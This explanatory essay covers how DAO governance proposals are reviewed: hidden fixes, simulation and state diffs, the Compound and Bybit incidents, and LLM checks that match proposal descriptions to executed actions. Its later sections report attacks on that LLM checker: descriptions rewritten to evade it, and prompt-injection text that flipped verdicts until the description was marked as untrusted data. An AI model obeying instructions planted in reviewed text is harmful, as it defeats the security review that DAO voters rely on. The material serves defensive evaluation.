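So far, the aim has been to ensure that the code people read is the code that runs. But MakerDAO once had a procedure in which voters approved code they could not read. *MIP15* (Barnes and St.Louis, 2020) called it a "dark spell" and reserved it for repairing critical bugs.

Their reason was that anyone can inspect an ordinary spell during the waiting period. If the spell repairs a flaw, a skilled attacker can work out the flaw and exploit it before the repair takes effect. The alternative was an unplanned Emergency Shutdown of the whole system. A dark spell was allowed only for a bug that could cause significant economic damage and that someone could feasibly exploit, immediately or soon, during normal operation. Members then had 24 hours to vote on the fix, separately from any other business.

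MakerDAO's *dss-darkspell* explains that the developers could use CREATE2 to calculate the fix's address before deploying it. They put this address and the expected code hash into the spell, where voters could see both but not the code. The sample program in *Darkfix Technical Overview* deploys the fix and runs it in one transaction after the wait. Outsiders would see the code only as it took effect, or moments earlier if the developers sent the transaction through Ethereum's public queue.

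DSPause would have stopped the developers from substituting another program after the vote. But the hash was no evidence that the hidden program repaired anything. A dishonest developer, or an intruder on the developers' computers, could have used the same description for a spell that emptied the system. The usual review could not have caught this, because *Auditing Executive Spells* has the reviewer confirm that the code is visible before examining it.

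Barnes and St.Louis acknowledged that the procedure required trust in the developers. They provided for a trusted third party to coordinate the discussion, confirm the urgency and help write a public account afterwards. But they did not require this party to read the code or confirm that it matched the hash. MakerDAO's list of trusted third parties was also empty, so these duties fell to the developers.

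A stronger version would have several outside auditors read the fix in confidence, recompute the hash and publish signed confirmations before the vote. Voters would still have to trust someone, but one dishonest team could no longer deceive them on its own. The public account afterwards helps assign blame but can't return stolen money. A later MakerDAO decision made MIP15 obsolete.

Tezos developers have released some urgent fixes without a formal vote on the code. Nomadic Labs, a company that develops Tezos, describes one case in its *Incident Report* (2023). In February 2023 it found a bug that could have stopped the chain from producing blocks, and fixed it "quickly and silently". On 7 March it announced Mumbai 2, a corrected version of Mumbai, the protocol then going through the voting procedure. Delegates passed the original Mumbai, but on 29 March the nodes activated Mumbai 2 through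 an override in their software. The approved hash was therefore binding only as long as node operators chose to follow it.

Anyone could read the replacement for three weeks before it ran, and Nomadic Labs reports no controversy over it. An earlier patch to the Babylon protocol differed from the original by two lines, and Nomadic Labs urged people to inspect the source behind the new hash. But exceptions like this can become routine. After replacing one protocol by override and preparing an urgent upgrade to another within weeks, Nomadic Labs (2024) acknowledged that such measures were not isolated events.

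Nomadic Labs could safely publish the Mumbai fix because the bug put no funds at risk, and restarting the affected nodes would have got the chain running again. If a flaw let anyone empty a treasury, making the source code public for three weeks would probably give attackers all they needed to exploit it. In that case, a secret fix checked by outside auditors seems better.

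## Run the proposal in advance and list what it changes

A code hash guarantees that the program reviewers examined is the one that will run, but reviewers still have to find out what it does. The most direct way is to run it on a private copy of the blockchain. The simulation produces an execution trace of the program's calls and a state diff, which lists every stored value that changed. A blockchain's programs and data are public, so anyone can do this while the vote is open.

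### From a copied chain to a list of changes

Running the payload on its own usually fails, because the contracts it calls accept such instructions only from the DAO's governance system. Cai and colleagues get around this by simulating the whole procedure. Their software first builds a profile of each DAO from its past transactions. The profile records which functions members call to propose, vote and execute, how long each stage lasts, and which addresses have voted before. The software then takes a new proposal through four steps:

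1. It copies Ethereum's state at the block just after submission, before anyone has voted.
2. It moves the copy's clock past the delay before voting and casts votes in favour from the addresses of real past voters. An invented address would have no voting power.
3. It moves the clock past the end of voting and queues the proposal in the timelock, if there is one.
4. It moves the clock past the wait, executes the proposal and records the trace.

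Foundry, a testing toolkit, makes this possible by letting a script act as any address on the copy without the private key. The simulated vote is used to execute the payload with the permissions it would have if the proposal passed, not to predict whether it will pass.

Raw traces are long, so the software removes calls that only read data and anything the simulation script itself added. It also drops whatever happens inside a `delegatecall`, on the grounds that this mostly duplicates other entries. Dropping it seems risky, because the replacement code at Tornado Cash ran through `delegatecall` and wrote false balances straight into the governance contract's storage. A trace filtered this way might have shown very little of that, whereas a state diff would have listed every altered balance, so there is good reason to check both.

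Cai and colleagues tested the method on 358 Ethereum DAOs that had published their source code and had executed at least one proposal. It worked for 332 of the DAOs (92.7%) and produced traces for 9,098 of their 10,190 executed proposals (89.3%). The failures came from transactions that reverted (stopped and undid their own effects), outside data such as prices that was unavailable at the copied block, and unusual voting rules. All 10,190 proposals had run successfully on the real chain, so those that reverted in simulation probably did so because conditions on the copy differed from those at the real execution.

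Cai and colleagues report that none of the failures produced a wrong trace without warning. A reviewer would therefore know that the simulation had failed and could examine the proposal by hand. The figures cover only DAOs that vote on Ethereum itself with Governor-style contracts, and proposals that span several blockchains are harder to simulate.

### Seatbelt's reports

The exchange Uniswap has had a tool for simulating proposals since 2022. When Uniswap moved to a new voting contract in August 2021, its developers found and fixed a minor bug. Uniswap Labs' *Adding a “Seatbelt” to Secure Governance Proposals* (2022) cites that bug as a reminder that proposals are often impossible to reverse. After the fix, Uniswap Labs and the software company ScopeLift built the tool, Seatbelt, which at launch checked for new proposals every hour and published the simulation results.

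Tally's *Seatbelt for governance* describes a tool that shows reviewers the stored values that change, the contracts the payload calls, the events it emits (entries in the blockchain's log), compiler warnings, and the findings of a program that scans source code for common mistakes. Seatbelt also checks whether each contract has verified source code. It overrides the copy's time, block number and voting threshold instead of replaying the vote as Cai and colleagues do. It runs for Uniswap, Compound and ENS, which manages names on Ethereum. In several Compound votes it caught transactions that would have reverted, in time for the proposers to fix them.

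Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, tells proposers to check the result of the Seatbelt simulation before submitting. The two main voting sites, Agora and Tally, run it as part of posting a proposal. Tally has also shown a "Security Report" tab on every Uniswap proposal since 21 June 2025.

That tab partly addresses the complaint by Cai and colleagues that previews on Tally come from the proposer and so prove nothing about the payload that will run. Seatbelt's code is public, so a delegate can run it on the submitted payload and compare the output with the published report. A useful report states the payload and the block the run started from, because nobody can repeat the run without them.

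### An Optimism upgrade, line by line

Seatbelt reports which values change, but the reader has to decide whether they should change. In Optimism's upgrade process, the expected changes are written down beforehand. Optimism is a group of blockchains that process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and post their results to Ethereum, where anyone can dispute a false one. Upgrades need signatures from the Optimism Foundation and a Security Council. Before signing, each signer simulates the upgrade and compares the result with the expected changes, which are listed in a validation file.

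Cantina's *Layer 2 audit for Optimism Prestate Update* reproduces the two files for Upgrade 15a, one for OP Mainnet and Ink and the other for Unichain. The upgrade was to change one value on these three chains, the "prestate", which is a hash that identifies the program used to settle disputes.

The file for OP Mainnet and Ink first decodes the calldata, which has layers. The outermost call is to a contract that runs a batch of instructions, and the batch contains a single item. That item uses `delegatecall` to run a function named `updatePrestate` from Optimism's upgrade contract. The function receives two entries, one for each chain, and both contain the new hash, which begins 0x0368. So far this matches the stated purpose. The state diff is as follows, with addresses shortened:

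| Where | Stored value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP Mainnet's dispute factory | Contract for disputes open to anyone (type 0) | 0x5738…b32b | 0x89d6…92f8 |
| OP Mainnet's dispute factory | Contract for restricted disputes (type 1) | 0x1ae1…edfe | 0xa1e0…e777 |
| Ink's dispute factory | Type 0 contract | 0x499e…a554 | 0x3ccf…2342 |
| Ink's dispute factory | Type 1 contract | 0x436b…bca1 | 0x4064…7163 |
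| Four new contracts | Creation counter | 0 | 1 |
| Owner's wallet | Creation counter | 14 | 18 |
| Owner's wallet | Transaction counter | 14 | 15 |
| Foundation's or Council's wallet | Transaction counter | 24 or 25 | 25 or 26 |

The new hash does not appear anywhere in the table. Each dispute contract has the prestate built into its code, so the only way to change it is to deploy new contracts and point the factories at them. The first four lines do the pointing. The raw diff doesn't label them "type 0" and "type 1", though. It gives a 32-byte storage position, which a signer has to translate. The factory keeps its list of dispute contracts at position 101, and Ethereum's usual rule for such lists gives:

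```
position = keccak256(abi.encode(type, 101))
```

The result begins with 0x4d5a for type 1 and 0xffdf for type 0. Both match the positions in the diff, and a signer can recompute them with one command.

The counters provide a cross-check. Because of the `delegatecall`, the owner's wallet creates the new contracts. Its creation counter goes up by four, and the new contracts' addresses match the four in the "after" column. The remaining lines show that the owner's wallet and one of the signing groups each used a transaction number. The full diff also includes a record of the group's approval and, for the Council, a change to a contract called LivenessGuard that, according to the file, signers need not check.

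According to the file, signers should confirm that the listed changes "(and none others)" occur. If the upgrade had also changed the factory's owner, every line in the table would still be correct, and signers would have caught the extra change only by following this rule.

The diff doesn't show whether the four new contracts are harmless, because it lists only their addresses. Cantina's reviewer says they are identical to the old ones apart from the prestate. To verify this, a signer has to compare the code at those addresses with the old contracts' code.

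Each file also includes a "normalised" hash of the whole state diff. *superchain-ops*, the repository for Optimism's upgrade tasks, requires this hash so that its developers notice any unexpected change to the diff. The Foundation and the Council see slightly different diffs, but the file gives the same hash for both, so the normalising must leave out the lines that depend on who is signing. Signers can compare hashes in seconds, but a match shows only that their diff is the one the auditor examined, so someone must still have read and judged the lines.

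maurelian, an engineer at OP Labs, which develops Optimism's software, describes an earlier transaction that upgraded two chains and required signers to check more than 40 changes for each chain. Signers reported needing several hours per transaction. maurelian worried that people with so much to verify would neglect the most important items, such as the hash of the transaction they were signing.

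OP Labs now relies on the standard upgrade contract instead. Engineers review and test its code before anyone is asked to sign, and a script confirms that the deployed contract matches the reviewed version. Signers no longer check every line for upgrades that use this contract, but they still do for other transactions. This seems reasonable for an upgrade repeated across many chains. A one-off payload from an unfamiliar proposer has no such review history, and few DAO proposals would produce 40 changes anyway.

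### One run shows one future

A simulation uses particular values for the time, prices and settings, and any of them may differ when the proposal executes. Suppose a payload pays a $300,000 grant in ETH at that day's price. If the simulation uses a price of $3,000, the state diff shows a payment of 100 ETH. If the price halves before execution, the DAO pays 200 ETH. The simulation was correct for the price it used, but a voter who saw only that result would misjudge the risk.

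A reviewer can overwrite the price on the copied chain and run the payload again at several values, including extreme ones. The reviewer also needs to apply pending changes before running the payload, because another proposal may take effect first. Optimism's tools do this by default, running outstanding upgrade tasks first in a simulation so that signers see the effects in the order they will occur.

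Code that behaves differently depending on when it runs is harder to test. An attacker could write a payload that pays a grant if it runs before a certain date and empties the treasury if it runs later. Many DAOs let anyone execute an approved proposal, often within a window of several days, so the attacker could wait until after that date. A simulation that always executes the proposal as early as possible would show only the grant. Simulating it at both ends of the window helps, but a reviewer should also search the code for conditions that depend on the time, the block number or a price, and read what the code does in each case.

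Simulation tools can get the time wrong. Tally warned that basic simulations can miss timelock problems, so a proposal that worked in testing can fail after the vote and sometimes lock up funds. *governance-seatbelt*, a version of Seatbelt adapted for the Arbitrum blockchain, lists an incorrect time among its known faults. The error occurs because Arbitrum's proposals take effect across chains that number their blocks differently.

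For these reasons, a simulation run at the start of the vote is a poor basis for execution a week or more later. Seatbelt reruns its simulations every few hours from the current block, and the last run before execution matters most. That run should use the code hashes recorded earlier to check that the code hasn't changed, since a simulation of the old code doesn't show what its replacement will do.

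### Compound's Proposal 62

Even a simulation that predicts the execution perfectly can miss a serious bug. Compound, a lending project, pays users rewards in its own token, COMP. In September 2021, its members voted on a proposal to set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes* (Loewen, 2021) describes the proposal accurately and at length.

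The payload had only two actions, which named a new program for the contract that distributes rewards and then put that program into use. A simulation would have shown this, along with some newly initialised reward records that Loewen's description also mentioned. Several developers had helped with the code, and it had run on a test network for nearly a month. Members approved it by 729,781 votes to none, and it took effect on 29 September.

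Within hours it was clear that some users could claim far too much COMP. Compound keeps a running index for each market, and a user's reward depends on how far the index has risen since the value last recorded for that user. The new code started each index at 10³⁶. Some people had used a market before its index was set, so their recorded value was zero, and the code was supposed to raise that zero to the starting value. According to Rekt, the program had `>` in two places where it needed `>=`. In a market whose index was still exactly at the starting value, the correction didn't apply, and the program paid those users as if the index had climbed from zero.

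Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that, as of 14 October, users had wrongly claimed and returned 163,000 COMP, and had wrongly claimed but not returned about 200,000 more. Another 130,000 had been open to wrongful claims but remained in the contract. At the price of around $300 per token given in Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, users took roughly $109 million and kept about $60 million of it. Including the unclaimed tokens, the bug exposed about $148 million. Rekt's figures, $80 million in the first week and another $68.8 million that later moved into the vulnerable contract, add up to nearly the same amount.

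Compound's safeguards slowed the repair. Any change needed at least seven days to go through the vote and the timelock, as Blockworks explains. Within hours, a developer wrote a proposal to suspend the rewards, but cancelled it after the vote because it would have broken other projects' software. The actual fix ran on 8 October.

To find a bug like this, the simulation has to continue after the proposal executes. A reviewer could have existing borrowers and lenders from every market claim rewards on the copied chain, then compare the amounts with what they could have claimed under the old program. The bug affected six markets, and a single claim by an affected user would have produced an obviously wrong amount. The month on the test network probably missed the bug because accounts there didn't have the same history as real ones.

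### When the screen shows a different transaction

These checks all work only if reviewers are looking at the real payload. In February 2025, people approving a transaction for the exchange Bybit did not see the real one, and thieves took 401,347 ETH and other assets, together worth more than $1.4 billion. Bybit isn't a DAO, but its approval process was similar. At least three authorised people had to sign a transaction before the exchange's wallet would carry it out, and they read about it on a website run by Safe, the wallet's developer.

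Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how it worked. The attackers, a North Korean state group called Lazarus, got into a Safe developer's computer and added a few lines to the website's code. For everyone except Bybit, the site behaved normally. When a Bybit signer approved a transaction, the added code saved a copy of it, substituted another, sent that one to the signer's device for signing, and then put the original back on the page. The differences were small:

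| Field | A routine ETH transfer | What the signers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The receiving wallet | The attackers' contract |
| Amount of ETH | The sum to transfer | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A call to `transfer`, with an address and the number 0 |
| Operation | 0 (ordinary call) | 1 (`delegatecall`) |

The attackers gave their function the same name and form as `transfer`, the function that moves tokens, but it only wrote an address to the first position in storage. Bybit's wallet was a proxy, and that position held the address of the program the wallet ran. Because the wallet called the function with `delegatecall`, the function overwrote the wallet's own storage. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' program, which let them withdraw everything.

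A trace of this transaction could have looked like a transfer of zero tokens. The state diff would have been much harder to misread, because it would have shown a change to the wallet's program, which an ordinary payment never makes.

Signers normally keep their keys on a hardware wallet, a small device whose screen was the only place they might have noticed the change. Rivas and colleagues show that a device able to display the fields would have shown the changed operation and recipient, but as numbers and hexadecimal strings that few people would question. Bybit had also made a legitimate transfer with operation 1 a month earlier, so even a signer who noticed might have thought it normal. What the signers saw is partly guesswork. Bybit announced that two outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in on its systems, which suggests that the altered website was enough.

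A screen can also show a proposal incorrectly when there is no attacker. NIST's *CVE-2023-30542 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in OpenZeppelin's Governor that could cause this. A module that kept Governor compatible with older voting software accepted a proposal as two lists: the names of the functions to call, and the data to pass to them. If the list of names was shorter, the contract ignored the extra data, and the actions it belonged to would run with no calldata. But `getActions`, a query that software could use to look up a proposal, still returned the data as the proposer had written it.

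A voting site that relied on this query might have shown members a transfer or a change of settings that would never happen. The log entry that Governor made when it accepted the proposal was correct, so reviewers should take the details from there, just as they should take the details of MakerDAO's spells from the timelock's log. MITRE's *CVE-2023-30542* (2023) lists the affected versions as 4.3.0 up to, but not including, 4.8.3. Deployed contracts don't update themselves, so a DAO that still runs one of those versions should reject any proposal whose lists differ in length.

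### Decode and hash the payload on a second device

After the Bybit theft, the security company Trail of Bits recommended in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that signers recompute the transaction's hash with an independent script on a separate, secure computer and compare it byte by byte with the hash shown on the hardware wallet. It counts the thefts from WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million) as similar attacks on people and procedures, so the advice applies beyond one website.

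In the Bybit case, if the second computer had received the harmless transaction that the website displayed, its hash would have differed from the one on the hardware wallet, and the signer would have stopped. If the attackers had arranged for the second computer to receive the malicious transaction as well, the hashes would have matched, and the signer would have needed to decode and simulate the transaction on that computer to see the change to the wallet's program. Decoding alone isn't enough either, because without comparing hashes the signer might decode one transaction and sign another.

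Optimism's signers check that two hashes, one identifying the wallet and the other the transaction, match across the hardware wallet, their own simulation and the validation file. maurelian stresses that this check remains essential for every transaction, including the upgrades for which signers no longer read the whole state diff.

These checks are easier when a wallet can do less. Trail of Bits suggests disabling `delegatecall` or making each signature valid for only one specific program. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit needed a wallet that could only make transfers, because that wallet's requests would have been short enough to read on the device. A DAO's governance contract can't be that limited, because its purpose is to change other contracts, but a DAO could keep most of its money in a separate contract that only makes payments.

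A DAO member who votes through Governor can do a version of the same check. The member can use a second device, with software that doesn't depend on the voting site, to read the proposal's actions from the log, decode them and simulate them. The member can also recompute Governor's identifier for the proposal and compare it with the one in the vote that the wallet is about to sign. The signing request also contains the member's choice as a number, with 1 meaning in favour. Anyone who checked that number in 2021 would have discovered Tally's bug the first time they tried to vote against a proposal.

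## Check the description against every executed action

A simulation gives reviewers a list of the actions a proposal executes. To find a mismatch, they go through the list and check that the description mentions each action. An action that it doesn't mention may be an attack, something the author carelessly left out, or a technical step that the author didn't think worth explaining.

### How often description and code disagree

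Published estimates run from about 5% of proposals to more than 90%, mainly because researchers disagree about how much a description has to say.

The highest comes from Ma, Jiang and colleagues, in *Understanding Security Issues in the DAO Governance Process* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 preprint. Of 35,518 proposals, they judged only 3,018 (8.5%) consistent. The others divide as follows:

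- 22,042 had no sentence that described the code.
- 2,384 had a description but no code.
- 8,268 had a description that left out a function the code calls, or an address, number or other value that the code passes to a function.
- None had a description that denied an action the code performs.

These and the consistent proposals add up to 194 more than the total because the figures for DAOs that built their own voting systems contain an error.

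This standard is strict. OpenZeppelin's example description, "Give grant to team", would fail it even if the team got the money, because it names neither the wallet nor the amount. Ma and colleagues found that descriptions omit such details much more often than they omit functions, counting 45,507 unmentioned values and 9,515 unmentioned functions. One platform, Aragon, accounts for 18,581 of the 22,042 proposals that did not describe their code, so the overall rate depends heavily on the habits of Aragon's users.

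The preprint by Ma and colleagues puts the share of inconsistent proposals at over 60% in its abstract and over 90% in its text. The two figures probably measure different things. Only 34% of proposals gave any information about their code, so 66% gave none. Fewer than 30% of those that gave some explained the code completely, which leaves about 90% of all proposals without a full explanation.

Cai and colleagues apply a looser standard, under which a description has to mention each action or let a reader infer it. Their software flagged 671 of 10,190 executed proposals. They confirmed 544 of these by hand (5.3% of the total) and left 127 undecided. The confirmed cases are the 69 malicious and 475 irresponsible proposals. Typical irresponsible proposals had a few words of test text as the description of several actions, or announced an "update" that also changed an administrator.

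For a separate accuracy test, two experts applied the same standard by hand to 3,864 executed proposals from the voting site Tally and found 893 mismatches (23%). Ma and colleagues had found 85% of Tally proposals inconsistent, so most of the gap between the two studies comes from the standard rather than the choice of DAOs.

The 5% and the 23% are harder to reconcile. Both samples contain executed proposals from Ethereum DAOs and should overlap a good deal, yet the experts found more mismatches in the smaller sample than the software flagged in the larger one. The appendix also derives the same 69 malicious and 475 irresponsible cases from the 893, which leaves 349 mismatches in neither class. It seems safest to treat the 69 malicious cases as a rough count.

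### Pepe Cash, YAM and Beanstalk

The Pepe Cash description was false about the amount and the recipient, and probably about the source of the tokens too. It described 4.026 trillion tokens as 66% of one wallet's holdings, which implies that the wallet held 6.1 trillion, but the payload moved about twice that. `transfer` moves the caller's own tokens, and the caller here was the DAO's governance system.

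In the YAM attack, a reused description hid a transfer of control over the governance contract. Ma and colleagues report a $3.1 million loss in their text but list the attempt as blocked in their table of attacks. The table is probably right, because the news report they cite is about YAM safeguarding a $3.1 million treasury.

The Beanstalk attacker got about $182 million. Ma and colleagues attribute this to deception, although the attacker won the vote with borrowed tokens.

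Estimates of the losses from mismatches depend heavily on Beanstalk. Cai and colleagues state that a mismatch played a central role in 26 of 33 known governance attacks, with losses of about $201 million. They do not list the 26, but Beanstalk is almost certainly among them, since the nine other successful attacks in the table by Ma and colleagues add up to only about $9.4 million. If so, Beanstalk, where the description did not win the vote, accounts for around 90% of the losses, and the other 25 attacks account for about $19 million combined.

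Even in the smaller cases, many attackers did not try to deceive anyone. In eight of the 13 attacks in that table, the description did not mention what the code did. This omission counts as a mismatch, but it gives members no reason to vote in favour, so these attackers presumably had enough votes of their own or expected that nobody was watching. At Aggregated Finance, a proposal whose entire description was the letter "a" passed and moved 90 ETH.

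So the $201 million figure overstates the losses from false descriptions. It is a better guide to how often a check could have raised an alarm, because a payload with no explanation is suspicious no matter who votes for it. Such a check would not need AI to reject a one-letter description.

### Ask for a quotation for each action

The software that Cai and colleagues built uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For each action in the filtered execution trace, the software prompts the model to copy out the sentence or phrase in the description that justifies the action, or to report that there is none. The model must check each action separately, so a reassuring description does not justify an action it never mentions.

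High-risk actions need more specific evidence. They include moving, creating or destroying tokens; changing an owner or administrator; granting a role; and upgrading a contract. For these actions, the quotation has to contain an address, an amount or a named operation, and a general verb such as "update" is not enough.

Suppose a proposal's description is "Pay 50,000 USDC to the auditors at 0xA1 and update the fee settings." The addresses in this example are shortened.

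| Executed action | Best quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer 50,000 USDC to 0xA1 | "Pay 50,000 USDC to the auditors at 0xA1" | Accepted |
| Set the fee to 0.3% | "update the fee settings" | Accepted as low-risk |
| Grant the administrator role to 0xB2 | "update the fee settings" | Rejected: names no role or address |
| Upgrade the treasury contract | None | Flagged |

Because a fee change isn't on the high-risk list, the vague phrase in the second line would also cover a fee of 100%. A DAO could require a stated value or range for every number a payload sets. That would be closer to the standard of Ma and colleagues and would produce more flags.

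A further check, the "robustness guard", rejects quotations that do not appear word for word in the description, since language models sometimes invent them. It also rejects quotations that are so broad they could justify many different actions, or that are unrelated to the proposal's stated purpose.

Ordinary software could do part of this more reliably than a language model. A program can easily search a text for a quotation and compare addresses and amounts, whereas a language model can misread a string of 40 hexadecimal digits. This matters in a case like Pepe Cash, where the description gave the wrong address and amount. The language model is most useful for matching a sentence in ordinary language to an operation, which a program can't do.

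### When a flagged action carries out the promise

Cai and colleagues report a case from Fei, a project that issued a dollar-linked currency. According to the proposal's description, the DAO would transfer 34,038 vlAURA tokens to a buyer called Fishy for 94,000 DAI, another dollar-linked currency. But in the simulation, the payload called `changeProxyAdmin`, which gives someone else control over a proxy contract and its upgrades. Cai and colleagues call this an attempted takeover of the DAO.

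It was more probably a sale. Fei's DAO was winding up and looking for buyers in August 2022, but the vlAURA tokens could not leave the contract that held them until November. In *[ARC] Purchase veBAL from Tribe DAO*, MatthewGraham (2022) told members of another DAO, Aave, that Fei's DAO could hand over these tokens by making the buyer the administrator of the proxy. The formal draft of that purchase, *[ARC] Purchase vlAURA from Tribe DAO* (MatthewGraham, 2022), lists the change of administrator as a step in the sale. The tokens were worth about $109,000 at the time, so 94,000 DAI is a believable price for tokens the buyer could not yet move. The buyer may also have been well known at Fei, as Fei's *FIP-96* (2022) records that a candidate named Fishy came eighth in a vote for nine council seats.

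Cai and colleagues describe a second Fei proposal as the same trick. But Tally's *TIP-121c* (2022) openly describes it as a sale of another locked holding, veBAL, to Aave Companies for 1 million DAI, and lists `changeProxyAdmin` among the actions. Olympus' *OIP-115*, in which a different DAO considered bidding for the same holding, explains that veBAL cannot be transferred but the contract that holds it can change owners.

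The software was still right to flag these proposals, because neither description told voters that the administrator would change, though one more sentence would have been enough. A reviewer can then determine what the change means by finding out who the new administrator is, what else the proxy controls, and whether the buyer's payment is secured.

Other examples in the same study look similar. Proposals at Flux and Ondo had titles about decentralising their price sources, and executed `acceptOwnership`. Cai and colleagues treat the titles as cover for a change of control. In the usual design, however, `acceptOwnership` makes the caller the owner, and the caller was the DAO's governance system. If these contracts follow that design, the DAO was taking control of them, which fits the titles. At Kroma, the description gave a new address for a council member, and the payload destroyed one membership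 token and created another, as one would expect when a council moves a membership to a new address.

By contrast, Pepe Cash looks like plain theft, as does the 90 ETH transfer at Aggregated Finance. But the Aggregated Finance transfer should not count as malicious under the study's own rule, which requires a description that actively obscures or contradicts the action. A language model can flag an action that no sentence in the description covers, but whether that action is an attack depends on who controls the addresses and what the contracts do, which can't be determined from the description.

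### How many mismatches the method catches

Cai and colleagues first compared several methods on 144 labelled proposals. Every method with a language model used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The percentages they report imply that 88 of the proposals were mismatches and 56 were not, which gives the following counts.

| Method | Mismatches caught (of 88) | Matching proposals flagged (of 56) |
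|---|---|---|
| Search the description for every function name | 86 | 56 |
| Search for the names of high-risk functions only | 35 | 20 |
| Ask the model for an overall verdict | 41 | 26 |
| Give the model a list of inconsistency types, then ask | 82 | 48 |
| Ask for a quotation for each action | 73 | 14 |
| Ask for quotations, with the stricter rule for high-risk actions | 88 | 23 |

The overall verdict caught 46.6% of the mismatches, but it did no better than picking proposals at random would have. Of the 67 proposals it flagged, 61% were mismatches, the same share as in the whole set. The search for every function name caught nearly all of them, but only because it flagged 142 of the 144 proposals.

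The 100% in the last row is somewhat lucky. When Cai and colleagues varied how many times the model answered, a single answer caught 93.2% of mismatches, and the majority of three, five or seven answers caught 97.7%. They also used these 144 proposals to choose the method, so the method may do worse on new ones. Taking three answers worked about as well as taking five and cost about 5 cents per proposal.

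On the 3,864 proposals that experts had labelled, the full system had a recall of 98.3% (the share of mismatches it caught) and a precision of 81.7% (the share of its flags that were correct). In approximate counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 893 mismatches | 878 | 15 |
| 2,971 matching proposals | 197 | 2,774 |

Without the robustness guard, the system would have missed about 157 mismatches instead of 15, and raised about the same number of false alarms as it did with the guard. Most of the false alarms came from vague but harmless descriptions, which a reviewer might want to send back anyway.

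Precision depends on how common mismatches are. If only 1 in 100 proposals had a mismatch, the same error rates would produce about 66 false alarms for every 10 real cases.

The experts' labels also limit what the test can show. The two experts used nearly the same rule as the software, labeling a proposal a mismatch if its description did not account for some action in the filtered trace. They agreed on 98.5% of proposals, so the rule is clear enough to apply. But the high recall shows that the software applies the rule as an expert would, and is weaker evidence of how well it finds deception. The experts and the software also worked from the same filtered trace, so if the filter removed a harmful action, both would have passed the proposal and the test would have counted that as a success.

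Cai and colleagues published the 144 proposals but not the complete set of traces. Tally was shutting down by April 2026 (tommy, 2026, *Return Unused DAO Funds to Tally Safe Treasury*), so anyone repeating the larger test may also have to collect the descriptions from the blockchain.

The 2025 study by Ma and colleagues tested its methods on 13 real attacks and flagged all of them. It caught Tornado Cash by checking for replaceable code, and the other 12 by comparing descriptions with code. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method that flagged 91.5% of proposals at random, the same share as theirs, would catch all 12 about a third of the time.

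### Newer models are not clearly better

Cai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot, asking first for an overall verdict and then for a quotation for each action. They left the stricter rule for high-risk actions out of this test.

| Model | Recall, overall verdict | Recall, quotations | Precision, quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
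| GPT-4.1 | 57.1% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.5% | 98.9% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.8% | 98.5% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 85.7% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% |

Every model caught more mismatches when it had to quote. The models otherwise differ mostly in how readily they flag a mismatch. GPT-5 missed almost none, but two in five of its flags were wrong. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, did about as well as GPT-4o. Small differences between models mean little, because the percentages imply that the models did not all face the same test. The percentages fit a test with 88 mismatches for GPT-4o, 77 for Claude Fable 5 and 66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

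The models may have done poorly on overall verdicts partly because of how the question was worded. They had to say whether the execution contained malicious or hidden behaviour that the description did not mention, while the labels counted any undescribed action. A model that recognised an omission as harmless could reasonably have answered no and been marked wrong. This might explain why Claude Fable 5 caught so few mismatches with the first question but was right about 79% of those it flagged. In a fairer comparison, the models would give an overall verdict on whether the description covers every action.

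### An attacker who knows the method

Anyone can read the published instructions and write a description designed to pass. Cai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite 84 descriptions over four rounds, leaving the harmful payloads unchanged. About 30% of attempts succeeded when GPT-4o had the exact instructions, and about 20% when it had only the general method.

A model also studied the successful attempts and wrote new rules to stop them. On unseen proposals, the system stopped 66.7% of attacks with the added rules and 77.8% without them. The new rules seem to have been too specific to the attacks they were based on. A requirement that the description state an address or an amount is harder to get round, because a description that states it truthfully also warns the voters.

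Real attacks would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest. In the test, an attempt counted as a failure if either the software flagged it or another copy of GPT-4o, standing in for the voters, noticed the dangerous recipient or amount. This stand-in saw the description alongside the actions the payload would really take, which real voters seldom look at. The software alone must therefore have caught no more than the reported 70% to 80%, and possibly much less.

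The attacker was also no more capable than the system it attacked. A real attacker could use a newer model and run the published software in private until a description passed, rather than stopping after four rounds.

A description can also contain instructions to the language model instead of information for voters. Without protection, the most effective of the four wordings tested reversed the model's verdict in 60% of cases, and at least one of the four did so in 68%. When Cai and colleagues marked the description as untrusted and told the model to treat everything in it as data, the success rate fell to 4%, a single case. That implies a sample of only about 25 cases, which is too small to rule out a true rate of nearly 20%.

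A reviewer can reduce this risk further by using ordinary software for the fixed comparisons of addresses and amounts, since it ignores any instructions in the text. The attacker in the rewriting test could change only the words, but the payload also needs checking because a real attacker could move the harmful step into a `delegatecall`, which the trace filter drops.

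## Compare the old and new rules by what they permit

When a proposal replaces one rule with another, its execution trace may contain only the action that stores the new rule. A description that mentions this action covers the whole trace, but reviewers still don't know which requests the new rule treats differently from the old one.

A semantic diff lists the requests that the old and new rules decide differently. A text diff, which lists the characters or lines that differ, is a poor guide here because deleting two characters may change many decisions, while rewriting a whole page may change none.

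### What one pair of brackets can do

Suppose a DAO's treasury automatically pays any request that meets a rule. Each request has a risk score, which is a whole number from 0 to 100, and between 0 and 3 signers, so there are 101 × 4 = 404 possible requests. A member proposes to "remove redundant brackets":

```
Old:  risk < 70 and (risk < 40 or signers >= 2)
New:  risk < 70 and risk < 40 or signers >= 2
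```

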